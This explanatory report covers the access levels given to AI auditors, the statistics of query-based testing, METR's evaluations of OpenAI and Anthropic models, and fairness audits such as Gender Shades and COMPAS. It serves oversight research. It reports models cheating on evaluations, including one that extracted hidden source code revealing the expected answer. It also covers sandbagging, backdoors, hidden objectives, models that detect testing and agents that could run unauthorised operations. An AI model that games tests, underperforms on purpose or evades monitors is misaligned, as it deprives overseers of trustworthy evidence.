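# Black-Box and White-Box Access for AI Auditors

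## What an AI auditor can be given access to

An AI audit is a structured assessment of an AI system, or of the company that develops it, against stated criteria. Regulators, contracted testing firms and academics carry out audits from outside the company, and they depend on the developer for most of what they examine. One auditor may get the same chat window as the public, while another gets a version of the model with its safety filters switched off, and a third is allowed to work at the company and inspect the model's internals. Because of such differences in access, two competent auditors can test the same model and reach different conclusions.

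*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a financial advisory firm deploys an assistant built on another company's language model. Over several weeks, the assistant begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training examples, a corrupted entry in the documents the assistant consults, hostile instructions hidden in text it reads, a model update, or a weak check on its tools. The advisory firm has the logs and prompts, so it can trace a corrupted document, but it cannot inspect the model itself. The model's developer can test whether poisoned training examples produced the behaviour. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to infer the cause with much less confidence.

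Some experimental evidence also supports this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an auditing game in which researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the result alone doesn't show which of them mattered.

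### The parts of a model and the product around it

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. For example, one of the small classifiers that Goyal and colleagues trained for their experiments takes five numbers describing a case, passes them through three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and produces a single score. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds a constant and passes the result on. Counting one constant per unit, the classifier has 865 learned numbers. The largest language model in the same study has 72 billion.

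Activations are the intermediate values that the model computes while it processes an input. The small classifier has 56 of them in its hidden layers, and they change with every input while the weights stay put. The raw scores at the end are the logits. A language model produces one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a standard formula turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

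*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then draws one token, and an ordinary user sees only that one. An auditor with the logits can also work out how likely the other two were.

Auditors can also be given access to gradients. A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity, such as the score for a harmful answer, would change if one of the numbers feeding into it changed slightly. Developers train a model using gradients with respect to its weights. Auditors can instead take gradients with respect to the input to find which change would push the output furthest toward a failure.

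Outside a laboratory, people use AI models as part of larger systems. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, distinguishes the model from the AI system, which also includes the interface, data pipelines, safety filters and deployment context. A system usually includes a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places ahead of the user's text), classifiers that block some inputs and outputs, and tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. When a chat assistant refuses a request, the cause may be the model's training, the system prompt or a filter. An auditor with only the chat window cannot tell which, and the difference matters because the model still has the underlying knowledge if someone later removes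 or evades a filter.

### Five kinds of access

Most later work builds on the vocabulary of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), which takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds two new ones.

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor design inputs, send them and analyse the outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inner workings, for instance the probabilities of output tokens or some of the activations. There are many shades of it.
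- **White-box access** covers the full system: weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune, which means to train the finished model further on a smaller set of examples.
- **De facto white-box access** lets the auditor run any analysis on the model indirectly, for example through a programming interface on the developer's servers, without being able to copy the weights.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of internal tests.

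They also set out which tests each kind of access permits. In condensed form:

| Test | Black-box | Grey-box | De facto white-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of test questions; attacks written by hand or found by trial and error | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by output probabilities | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by gradients | no | no | yes | yes | no |
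| Attacks on the activations; study of internal mechanisms | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Fine-tuning | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Review of training data, methods and source code | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Copying the weights | no | no | no | yes | no |

In the table, white-box and de facto white-box access differ only in whether the auditor can copy the model. None of the listed tests requires a copy, so the risk of theft alone doesn't justify a developer's refusal to allow deep testing if an interface can actually prevent the weights from being copied. Casper and colleagues consider the design of such interfaces an open research problem.

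The grey-box column describes only one common form of grey-box access, which is access to output probabilities. The definition also allows for some activations, and an auditor who receives activations from a few layers could study those layers, despite the "no" in the table. Outside-the-box access is a separate kind of access, not a level above white-box. An auditor can have every document about a model and be unable to query it, or download its weights and know nothing about its training data.

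Some developers publish their models' weights, which gives anyone white-box access. The evidence on what white-box methods can find comes mostly from these models. For closed models, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often work with black-box access, while internal teams may see everything, including the training pipeline.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors also see more of the organisation, through records of its governance and allocation of computing power and through interviews with staff. The paper recommends this because risk also arises from security practices and from models that a company uses only internally, which tests of a public product cannot assess.

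### Access levels AL1 to AL3

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the question of what access a given audit should get into model access, information about the model, and time. It combines these into access levels, each of which includes everything in the one before, and matches the levels to three possible readings of the word "appropriate" in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

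| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries before release; saved versions from during training; a helpful-only model; chain of thought; filters switched off on request | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data; control of how the model picks tokens; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with a custom loss function; full access to the filters |
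| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training data; system prompt; the developer's assertions about internal tests; safety measures | Tool configurations and sampling settings; detailed description of internal test methods | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
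| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step-changes, where the decision to release depends on the result |

A helpful-only model is a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and it is "raw" if it has not been summarized or filtered. A loss function measures the error that training tries to reduce. An auditor who can choose the loss function decides what the training rewards, as well as which examples it uses.

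Time is on the list because the other two are of little use without it. An auditor with one week cannot read a large body of internal reports or build a new test, and will mostly run tests that already exist. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week or less, while even the lowest access level calls for 20 business days. They also found no case, as of January 2026, of outside evaluators piloting white-box access on a closed model, so AL3 was still a proposal when they described it.

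The classification behind the access levels puts logits and some activations under grey-box access, but the itemised list for AL2, the grey-box level, leaves both out. Omitting the logits hardly matters, because log-probabilities for every candidate token equal the logits minus a constant and so preserve the differences between tokens. The missing activations matter a good deal, since nothing on the AL2 list can replace them, and a developer could therefore claim to have granted AL2 without showing an auditor any internal values.

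Charnock and colleagues treat the three aspects as connected but not interchangeable. Log-probabilities can partly make up for limited time, since they give steadier estimates from fewer samples. But a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on unwanted behaviour) remains very hard to find by querying, even for an auditor who has the complete training data. Goyal and colleagues add two resources that the access levels leave out: the number of queries an auditor can make and the computing power available for analysis. Both cost money, so an auditor with generous access but a small budget may still learn little.

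### Where the vocabularies clash

Two audit reports can use "grey-box" to describe very different kinds of access. Casper and colleagues say fine-tuning requires white-box or de facto white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserve white-box for fine-tuning with a custom loss function. The disagreement is partly about labels, because Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper also describes de facto white-box access as a very light shade of grey. But a commercial interface that accepts a file of examples and returns a retrained model lets the auditor alter the model's behaviour without providing activations or gradients, so grouping it with full internal access would overstate what the auditor got.

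Sources also classify training data differently. Casper and colleagues count it as outside-the-box access, while the RUSI report includes it in white-box access along with development documents, as do Dehghantanha and Homayoun. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also use "grey-box" differently, to mean access to logs, system prompts, document stores and records of tool use, but not to the model's internals. A bank that rents a model has this kind of access. A testing firm with log-probabilities but no system prompt would have grey-box access in the other sense, and the bank and the firm could not do each other's work.

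Papers differ even on what each access level includes. Hurel and colleagues say they draw on AL1 to AL3, but they place raw chain of thought and system prompts at AL2, while the original proposal places chain of thought and system prompts at AL1. A developer who withholds both would therefore meet AL1 under Hurel and colleagues' version but not under the original. The AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 to AAL-4, have a similar name but measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company, which nobody can yet do.

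The rest of this report uses the five terms as Casper and colleagues defined them, except that fine-tuning through an interface counts as grey-box. Training data, system prompts, internal documents and conversations with staff are outside-the-box. Queries to a helpful-only model, or to a model with its filters off, are still black-box because the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. But the public uses a different version, so an audit's results are meaningful only if the auditor states which version they tested.

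### Averages and worst cases

How much of this an auditor needs depends on the question. Take a fairness audit, which tests whether a system treats groups of people differently in ways that are unlawful or unjust. An employer uses a model to recommend applicants for interview, and the auditor wants to know whether it recommends men and women at the same rate. A simple measure is the demographic parity gap, the distance between the model's average prediction for one group and its average for the other:

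Δ = | average of *f*(*x*) for group 1 − average of *f*(*x*) for group 2 |

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 if the model recommends applicant *x* and 0 if it does not. If the model recommends 30% of the men and 24% of the women, the gap is 6 percentage points. The formula uses only the model's outputs. Goyal and colleagues write that these already contain the information such an audit needs, and that the main limit is the number of queries averaged. With 10,000 randomly drawn applicants, half from each group, the estimate will fall within about 2 points of the true gap 95% of the time, regardless of the model's internals.

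A dangerous-capability evaluation instead tests whether a model can carry out acts such as a cyberattack or the development of a weapon, or give serious help with them. Suppose that a model refuses to help plan an attack on a water utility unless the request has some unusual form, and that one in a million of the prompts an auditor might send has that form. The average answer is then almost perfectly safe, but that average is irrelevant because an attacker needs only one working prompt and can share it. If the auditor again draws 10,000 queries at random, the chance of missing every dangerous prompt is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%.

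Testers search for revealing prompts rather than drawing them at random, and greater access improves the search. Gradients show which way to change a prompt, and fine-tuning can bring out knowledge that refusals conceal. If the auditor gets a dangerous answer, black-box access was enough to show that the model can produce it. If not, the model may lack the capability, or the auditor may have missed the prompts that elicit it. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can rule out the second explanation without further assumptions. They argue that understanding the model's internal computation could provide evidence of absence that queries cannot, though they concede that nobody has yet scaled such a thorough analysis to large models.

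This distinction between the two kinds of audit is not strict. A hiring model can show no overall gap between men and women and still fail badly for older women with foreign degrees, so an auditor who does not know which subgroup to check is searching for a worst case. Casper and colleagues note that a system may also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased. Capability testers, meanwhile, often report averages, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes.

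## What an auditor can learn from questions and answers alone

A black-box test counts how many of a model's outputs, out of how many queries, showed a given behaviour. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a customer-service chatbot reveals another customer's personal details. The auditor samples questions from real conversations or writes similar ones, then sends each to the chatbot and records the answer. Because a language model draws its tokens at random, the same question can produce a safe answer once and a leak the next time, so the auditor may need to ask it repeatedly. A person or a second model then scores each answer against a written rule, and the auditor uses the scores to estimate how often the chatbot would leak personal details in use.

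Developers can do the first step, choosing inputs, better than outsiders. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took de-identified conversations between users and the previous model and had the new model write its own final reply to each. Software then labelled the new replies. An outside auditor who can only send queries lacks these conversations and has to guess what people ask. Scoring can go wrong even when the inputs are good. OpenAI traced one GPT-5.5 score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations.

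### The upper bound after a clean test

Suppose the auditor sends *n* independent queries and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

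*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 clean queries, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.1%. If people use the system 10 million times a day, that could mean up to 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the auditor can't tell from this test. To lower the bound to one failure a day, an auditor would need 30 million clean queries. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

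The formula also assumes that the queries are independent and the scoring is perfect. If the 3,000 queries are 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the auditor has only 300 independent results and the bound is 1%. If the scorer catches only four in five failures, the bound rises by a quarter, because some answers scored as clean may be failures.

### Inputs that the test did not draw

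The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If 1% of the chatbot's users write in Swahili, a random sample of 3,000 conversations will contain about 30 in Swahili. Even if all 30 answers are clean, the failure rate for those users could be as high as roughly 10%. That is consistent with the overall bound of 0.1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Usage also changes after the test. OpenAI warns that its own estimates reflect one point in time because the traffic they are based on changes.

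An auditor has to assume something about where the inputs come from. Cen and Alur explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that an auditor who assumes nothing about how the evidence arises cannot define the test's error rates.

An adversary breaks the assumption on purpose. The one-in-a-million prompt from the previous section is consistent with a bound of 0.1%, but for an attacker who knows it, the failure rate is 100%. An auditor searching for such prompts can choose each query based on earlier answers, which Cen and Alur say makes a test better at detecting violations. But if the search finds nothing, the auditor can't put the number of queries into the formula, because the queries no longer represent any population of users. In a September 2026 note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI likewise cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish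 reliability across settings.

An auditor with only black-box access can still use gradients, by building an attack on a model with published weights and then trying it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 had come from this method. They also describe some methods that use only trial and error as competitive against language models. But gradient-based methods tend to find strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try, so an auditor who relies on natural-sounding prompts will probably miss that type of failure.

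### The case for queries as the minimum

Despite these limits, Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. They compare it with three alternatives: the training data, the training procedure, and the model's architecture without its weights. An auditor can find signs of a problem in any of these, but only the finished model provides direct evidence about the system that people will use. Two models trained on the same data can differ in accuracy and fairness, because the result also depends on the training settings and on the random numbers from which training starts. Cen and Alur compare querying the finished model to crash-testing a car, as opposed to inspecting every component.

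They also make practical arguments for testing with queries. Queries reveal little about trade secrets or personal data. The auditor can run them before release and on situations that have not yet occurred, and can reuse the same test when the developer changes the architecture, as long as inputs and outputs keep the same form. The test is also easy to repeat. An auditor who wanted to test a human hiring committee this way would have to gather everyone involved and give them invented applications, and the members could behave better while someone was watching.

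Black-box results may not match a system's behaviour in practice, because a company can alter its answers for an auditor and some models can detect when they are being tested. Cen and Alur overstate the reliability of these results when they write that a match is guaranteed, though they list resistance to manipulation among the open problems. A company can also doctor documents, so the risk of manipulation is a poor reason to give an auditor documents instead of query access.

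What an auditor can conclude from a given number of queries also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and abandons it only if the evidence is strong enough. Suppose a rule allows a failure rate of at most 0.1%. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, a developer who allows only ten queries will almost certainly pass, and has little reason to allow more. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the developer benefits from giving access, because overturning the presumption takes about 3,000 answers without a failure.

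Cen and Alur warn that when audits are repeated, reusing data across tests invalidates the usual statistical guarantees, and errors accumulate even if the tests are independent. If an auditor calculates 20 independent bounds at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 64%.

### What queries leave out

Cen and Alur call black-box access necessary but accept that it is sometimes insufficient. For example, queries cannot reveal a developer's intentions, which matter in assigning blame under much of US law. Casper and colleagues object more strongly to audits that use only black-box access. There are so many possible inputs that auditors have to rely on rules of thumb to choose relevant ones, and such tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals).

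An audit's results also depend on which questions the auditor asks. Casper and colleagues note that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often, but a developer running the model on its own servers may still see them as they arrive.

Casper and colleagues also object that the auditor cannot test the parts of a system separately, so an auditor with only a chat window can't tell whether a filter or the model itself refused a request. But an auditor who can switch the filter off could tell with a few queries, so the objection applies more to poor black-box access than to black-box access in general.

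Questions and answers alone are a poor way to find out why a model made a decision. An auditor can ask a model why it rejected a loan applicant, but Casper and colleagues report that the reasons language models give tend not to match how they reached the decision. The auditor can also change one detail of the application at a time and see whether the decision changes. According to Casper and colleagues, many methods of this kind fail to identify the real causes reliably, and a dishonest developer can exploit them to make a harmful decision look innocent. This matters a lot where the law gives the rejected applicant a right to an explanation, but little if the auditor only needs to know how often the model rejects people.

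### Variants of query access

An auditor testing a public product may not know which model is answering. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the product contained several models, and smaller "mini" versions took over once a user reached a usage limit, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*. An auditor who sent 3,000 questions through the chat product could have received answers from several models. The auditor could have avoided this problem by using OpenAI's programming interface, which let developers choose a particular model.

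With a usage limit of 100 messages a day, an auditor needs 30 days to send 3,000 queries. Charnock and colleagues note that such limits may prevent statistically significant results, and that the safeguards in a released product can hide what the model is capable of. Tests with the filters on measure the risk from the product as sold. The auditor can get closer to the risk that would remain if the safeguards failed by testing with the filters off or using a helpful-only model.

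Access before release lets an auditor find a problem before it hurts anyone, but the model may still be changing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had this difficulty with OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR received one version on 4 November and another on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the second version was final, but warned the next day that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. Auditors sometimes get no early access. METR's *Evaluation reports* page lists its tests of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba as having no company involvement.

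Finally, auditors differ in how much of the model's reasoning they can read. If a model fails a task, its chain of thought can show whether it tried and got stuck, refused, or decided to underperform. A summary can leave out the sentence that shows which of these happened. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave models clues to questions the models couldn't otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the raw text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had used the clue. The experiment tested 2025 models, and the value of such text as evidence has been declining since then.

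### METR's evaluation of GPT-5

METR's evaluation of GPT-5, published on 7 August 2025, combined ordinary queries with reasoning traces and written assurances from OpenAI. It mainly measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create either of two dangers, AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster or AI that can obtain its own resources and evade shutdown.

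A short time horizon does not by itself show that a model can't do long tasks, because a model that failed them deliberately would get the same score. According to METR, automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating, which would otherwise have made the model appear more capable than it was.

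But the reasoning traces are only good evidence if the developer hasn't trained the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of them. An auditor can't settle that by querying the model, so METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about how it had trained and tested the model. The answers made METR more confident that the scores and monitoring results weren't misleading. METR redacted the checklist's exact wording and some longer extracts from the reasoning in the public report, but Lucas Sato of METR wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

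METR used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later, and this time published a summary of the assurances. The table lists each assurance and what would follow if it were false.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR | If it were untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Clean reasoning traces would prove little |
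| The model was not much better than earlier ones at sandbagging or tampering | Its measured capabilities fitted the trend in training compute, and OpenAI saw no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor | The monitor might miss sabotage that it would have caught in older models |
| METR's results agreed with OpenAI's own evidence | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted them, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | The measured time horizon could be far too low |
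| The model had no easy way to sabotage evidence or security at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety work, and required some human oversight of security-critical tasks | METR could not rely on what OpenAI reported about the model |

OpenAI also gave an assurance about METR's forecast that time horizons would stay below 20 hours for the next six months, but its answer was confidential, so readers cannot judge it. METR stated that it had not independently verified any of the assurances and assumed that they were true. The conclusion that the measured time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes reflected the model's real limits depended on these assurances, although the measurement itself did not.

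The reasoning traces were also weak evidence. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. By the 3/*n* rule, the model could still have considered it in up to about 3.7% of cases, even if the transcripts were a fair sample and the reviewers missed nothing. The sample was not fair, because 11 of the transcripts came from an early version of the model and 50 came from scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour. The reviewers may also have missed cases, because the automated monitor that screened most of the transcripts had caught only 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test. METR itself called this evidence weak, and relied more on the model's general unreliability and on how well its scores fitted the trend.

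### METR's later evaluations

By June 2026, METR had somewhat better access, but its measurement was less certain. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, raw chain of thought and updated answers about OpenAI's practices. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) if those attempts were discarded. METR considered none of these figures robust.

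METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI. It also warned that later models might misbehave less visibly because they had learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that checking for this is impossible in a traditional pre-release test and requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Tests of public models have also become less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

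In May 2026, a month before its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR published a report based on access that went well beyond queries. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let it examine their most capable internal models and some private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the depth of access let METR drop caveats that its earlier projects had needed.

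A later assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), included data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. However, Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster, but accepted that removing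 them makes METR's work harder for others to check.

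## The data and access that fairness audits need

METR's evaluations required increasingly deep access to the companies that build the models. A fairness auditor can often work with much less access to the model, but usually needs data about the people the model is used to assess. Researchers and regulators measure fairness in several ways, and the records an auditor needs depend on the measure.

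### Three measures of fairness

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to an employer, and that its model selects 400 of the men and 300 of the women for interview. The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest:

0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

US employment regulators treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The model's ratio falls below that threshold. New York City's bias-audit law also uses the impact ratio. To calculate the ratio, an auditor needs only the model's decisions and the sex of each applicant.

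The true-positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects. Suppose 500 of the men and 400 of the women were qualified, and the model selected 350 of those men and 280 of those women. The rate is 350/500 = 0.70 for men and 280/400 = 0.70 for women, so qualified men and women had the same chance of being selected. An auditor who has only decisions and group labels cannot calculate these rates, because they depend on who was qualified.

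With the extra data, an auditor can also explain the gap in selection rates. Seven of the ten percentage points arise because fewer women were qualified. The other three arise because the model selected 50 unqualified men but only 20 unqualified women. An unqualified man therefore had a 10% chance of an interview, compared with 3.3% for an unqualified woman. The true-positive rate does not measure this difference because it covers only qualified applicants.

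Calibration applies to models that give scores. A model is calibrated across groups if people with the same score turn out to have the predicted outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to:

P(outcome | score *s*, group 1) = P(outcome | score *s*, group 2), for every *s*

For a model that outputs only yes or no, the nearest equivalent is the share of selected applicants who are qualified. In this example, that share is 87.5% for men (350 of 400) and 93.3% for women (280 of 300), so the groups differ on this measure too.

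| Measure | Output needed from the model | Group labels | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | Decisions | Yes | No |
| Equal true-positive rates | Decisions | Yes | Yes, including for people the model rejected |
| Calibration | Scores | Yes | Yes, for people at every score |

Outcome data do not settle which measure to use. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the share of unqualified people whom the model selects, then

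share of selected who are qualified = TPR × *p* / (TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*))

If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different values of *p*, the left-hand side must also differ, unless the model never selects an unqualified person or never selects a qualified one. Any other model will look unfair on at least one of these measures.

The employer could also raise its impact ratio to 0.80 by interviewing 20 more unqualified women. That would satisfy the four-fifths rule without helping any qualified women, and an auditor without outcome data would not notice.

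### Missing outcomes and missing labels

An employer's records rarely contain everything in this example. The employer can find out how the 700 selected applicants perform, but not how the 150 qualified men and 120 qualified women it turned away would have performed. It can calculate the 87.5% and the 93.3%, but not the true-positive rates. To estimate those rates, an auditor could ask experts to rate a random sample of rejected applications, or the employer could interview a random sample of rejected applicants. However, the experts' ratings may be biased, and the employer may not want to pay for extra interviews.

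Group labels are often missing as well, because many companies do not record race or disability. An auditor can ask applicants or guess from names and addresses, but errors make a disparity look smaller. If the auditor assigns the wrong sex to 15% of the men and 15% of the women in the example, the apparent selection rates become 38.5% and 31.5%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.82, so the model passes even though its decisions are the same. Better labels require more personal data, which creates privacy risks.

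An auditor can get around both problems by inventing the applicants. If two résumés differ only in the name, the auditor knows which group each name suggests and that the candidates are equally qualified. But such pairs measure only the effect of the name. If the model penalises career breaks, and more women than men in the real pool have taken one, a test that changes only names will not show the resulting disadvantage to women.

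### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) used queries alone to audit three commercial online services, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. The auditors needed photographs of people whose gender and skin type they knew. Existing collections contained few darker-skinned women, so they assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale.

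The programs labelled between 87.9% and 93.7% of all the faces correctly. The error rates by group were very uneven:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru define these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make them the share of a program's "female" or "male" labels that were wrong. However, the published numbers add up only if each rate is the share of a group that the program misclassified. For Face++, error rates of 21.3% for the 566 women and 0.7% for the 704 men give the reported overall error of about 10%. The audit thus compared true-positive rates, which normally requires outcome data from the company, but these auditors could supply the correct answers themselves.

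Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether photo quality explained the result, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. They looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in that subset and nobody else.

If the auditors had seen only a company's own figure for overall accuracy, they would have missed the disparity. More access might have let them explain it. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a label, so the auditors could not test whether a different cut-off between "male" and "female" would have narrowed the gap. They suspected that the training data contained too few faces like those the programs got wrong, but none of the companies said in its descriptions what data it had used.

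### COMPAS

COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Journalists at the news organisation ProPublica audited it without querying it. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with the defendants' criminal records over the next two years. In one respect the journalists had less than black-box access, because they could not choose the inputs, but they had data on real outcomes, which they could not have obtained by querying the program.

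ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 42% of Black defendants but only 22% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The Washington Post (2016) showed that the scores were approximately calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants were about equally likely to reoffend at each of the ten risk levels. Both findings were correct. Recorded reoffending was more common among Black defendants, so COMPAS could not be calibrated and also wrongly flag both groups at the same rate. Without defendants' later criminal records, ProPublica could have shown only that Black defendants received higher scores, and nobody could have checked whether the scores were calibrated.

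Outcome data can also contain mistakes. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica had required two years of follow-up for people who did not reoffend, but had kept some reoffenders whose scores were too recent for that. This raised the apparent two-year reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The error distorts calibration, which depends on what share of people at each score reoffend. It barely affects the 42% and 22%, because those percentages are calculated only from people who did not reoffend. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data. *Predicting Crime*, a teaching exercise built on the same data, uses a file with 7,214 defendants and 53 columns.

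The records could not explain the disparity. COMPAS draws on answers to 137 questions, and Northpointe gave ProPublica only the basics of its formula, withholding the calculations as proprietary. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* later used public data to reconstruct parts of the formula. The reconstruction contradicted some of ProPublica's claims about the formula, including the assumption that the score changes linearly with age. It also suggested that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed. An auditor with the formula and the questionnaires could have checked this by recalculating individual scores.

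### Health costs and health needs

Hospitals in the United States use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one widely used product with records from a large hospital. They had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, the information that went into those scores, and the patients' later costs and illnesses. They also knew the training target, the quantity the developer had trained the software to predict.

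The software's target was the cost of a patient's care. The software was well calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, but it was badly biased as a measure of illness. Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients at the score above which the hospital automatically considered patients for the programme. Hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so software that accurately predicted spending underestimated how sick Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically considered from 17.7% to 46.5%.

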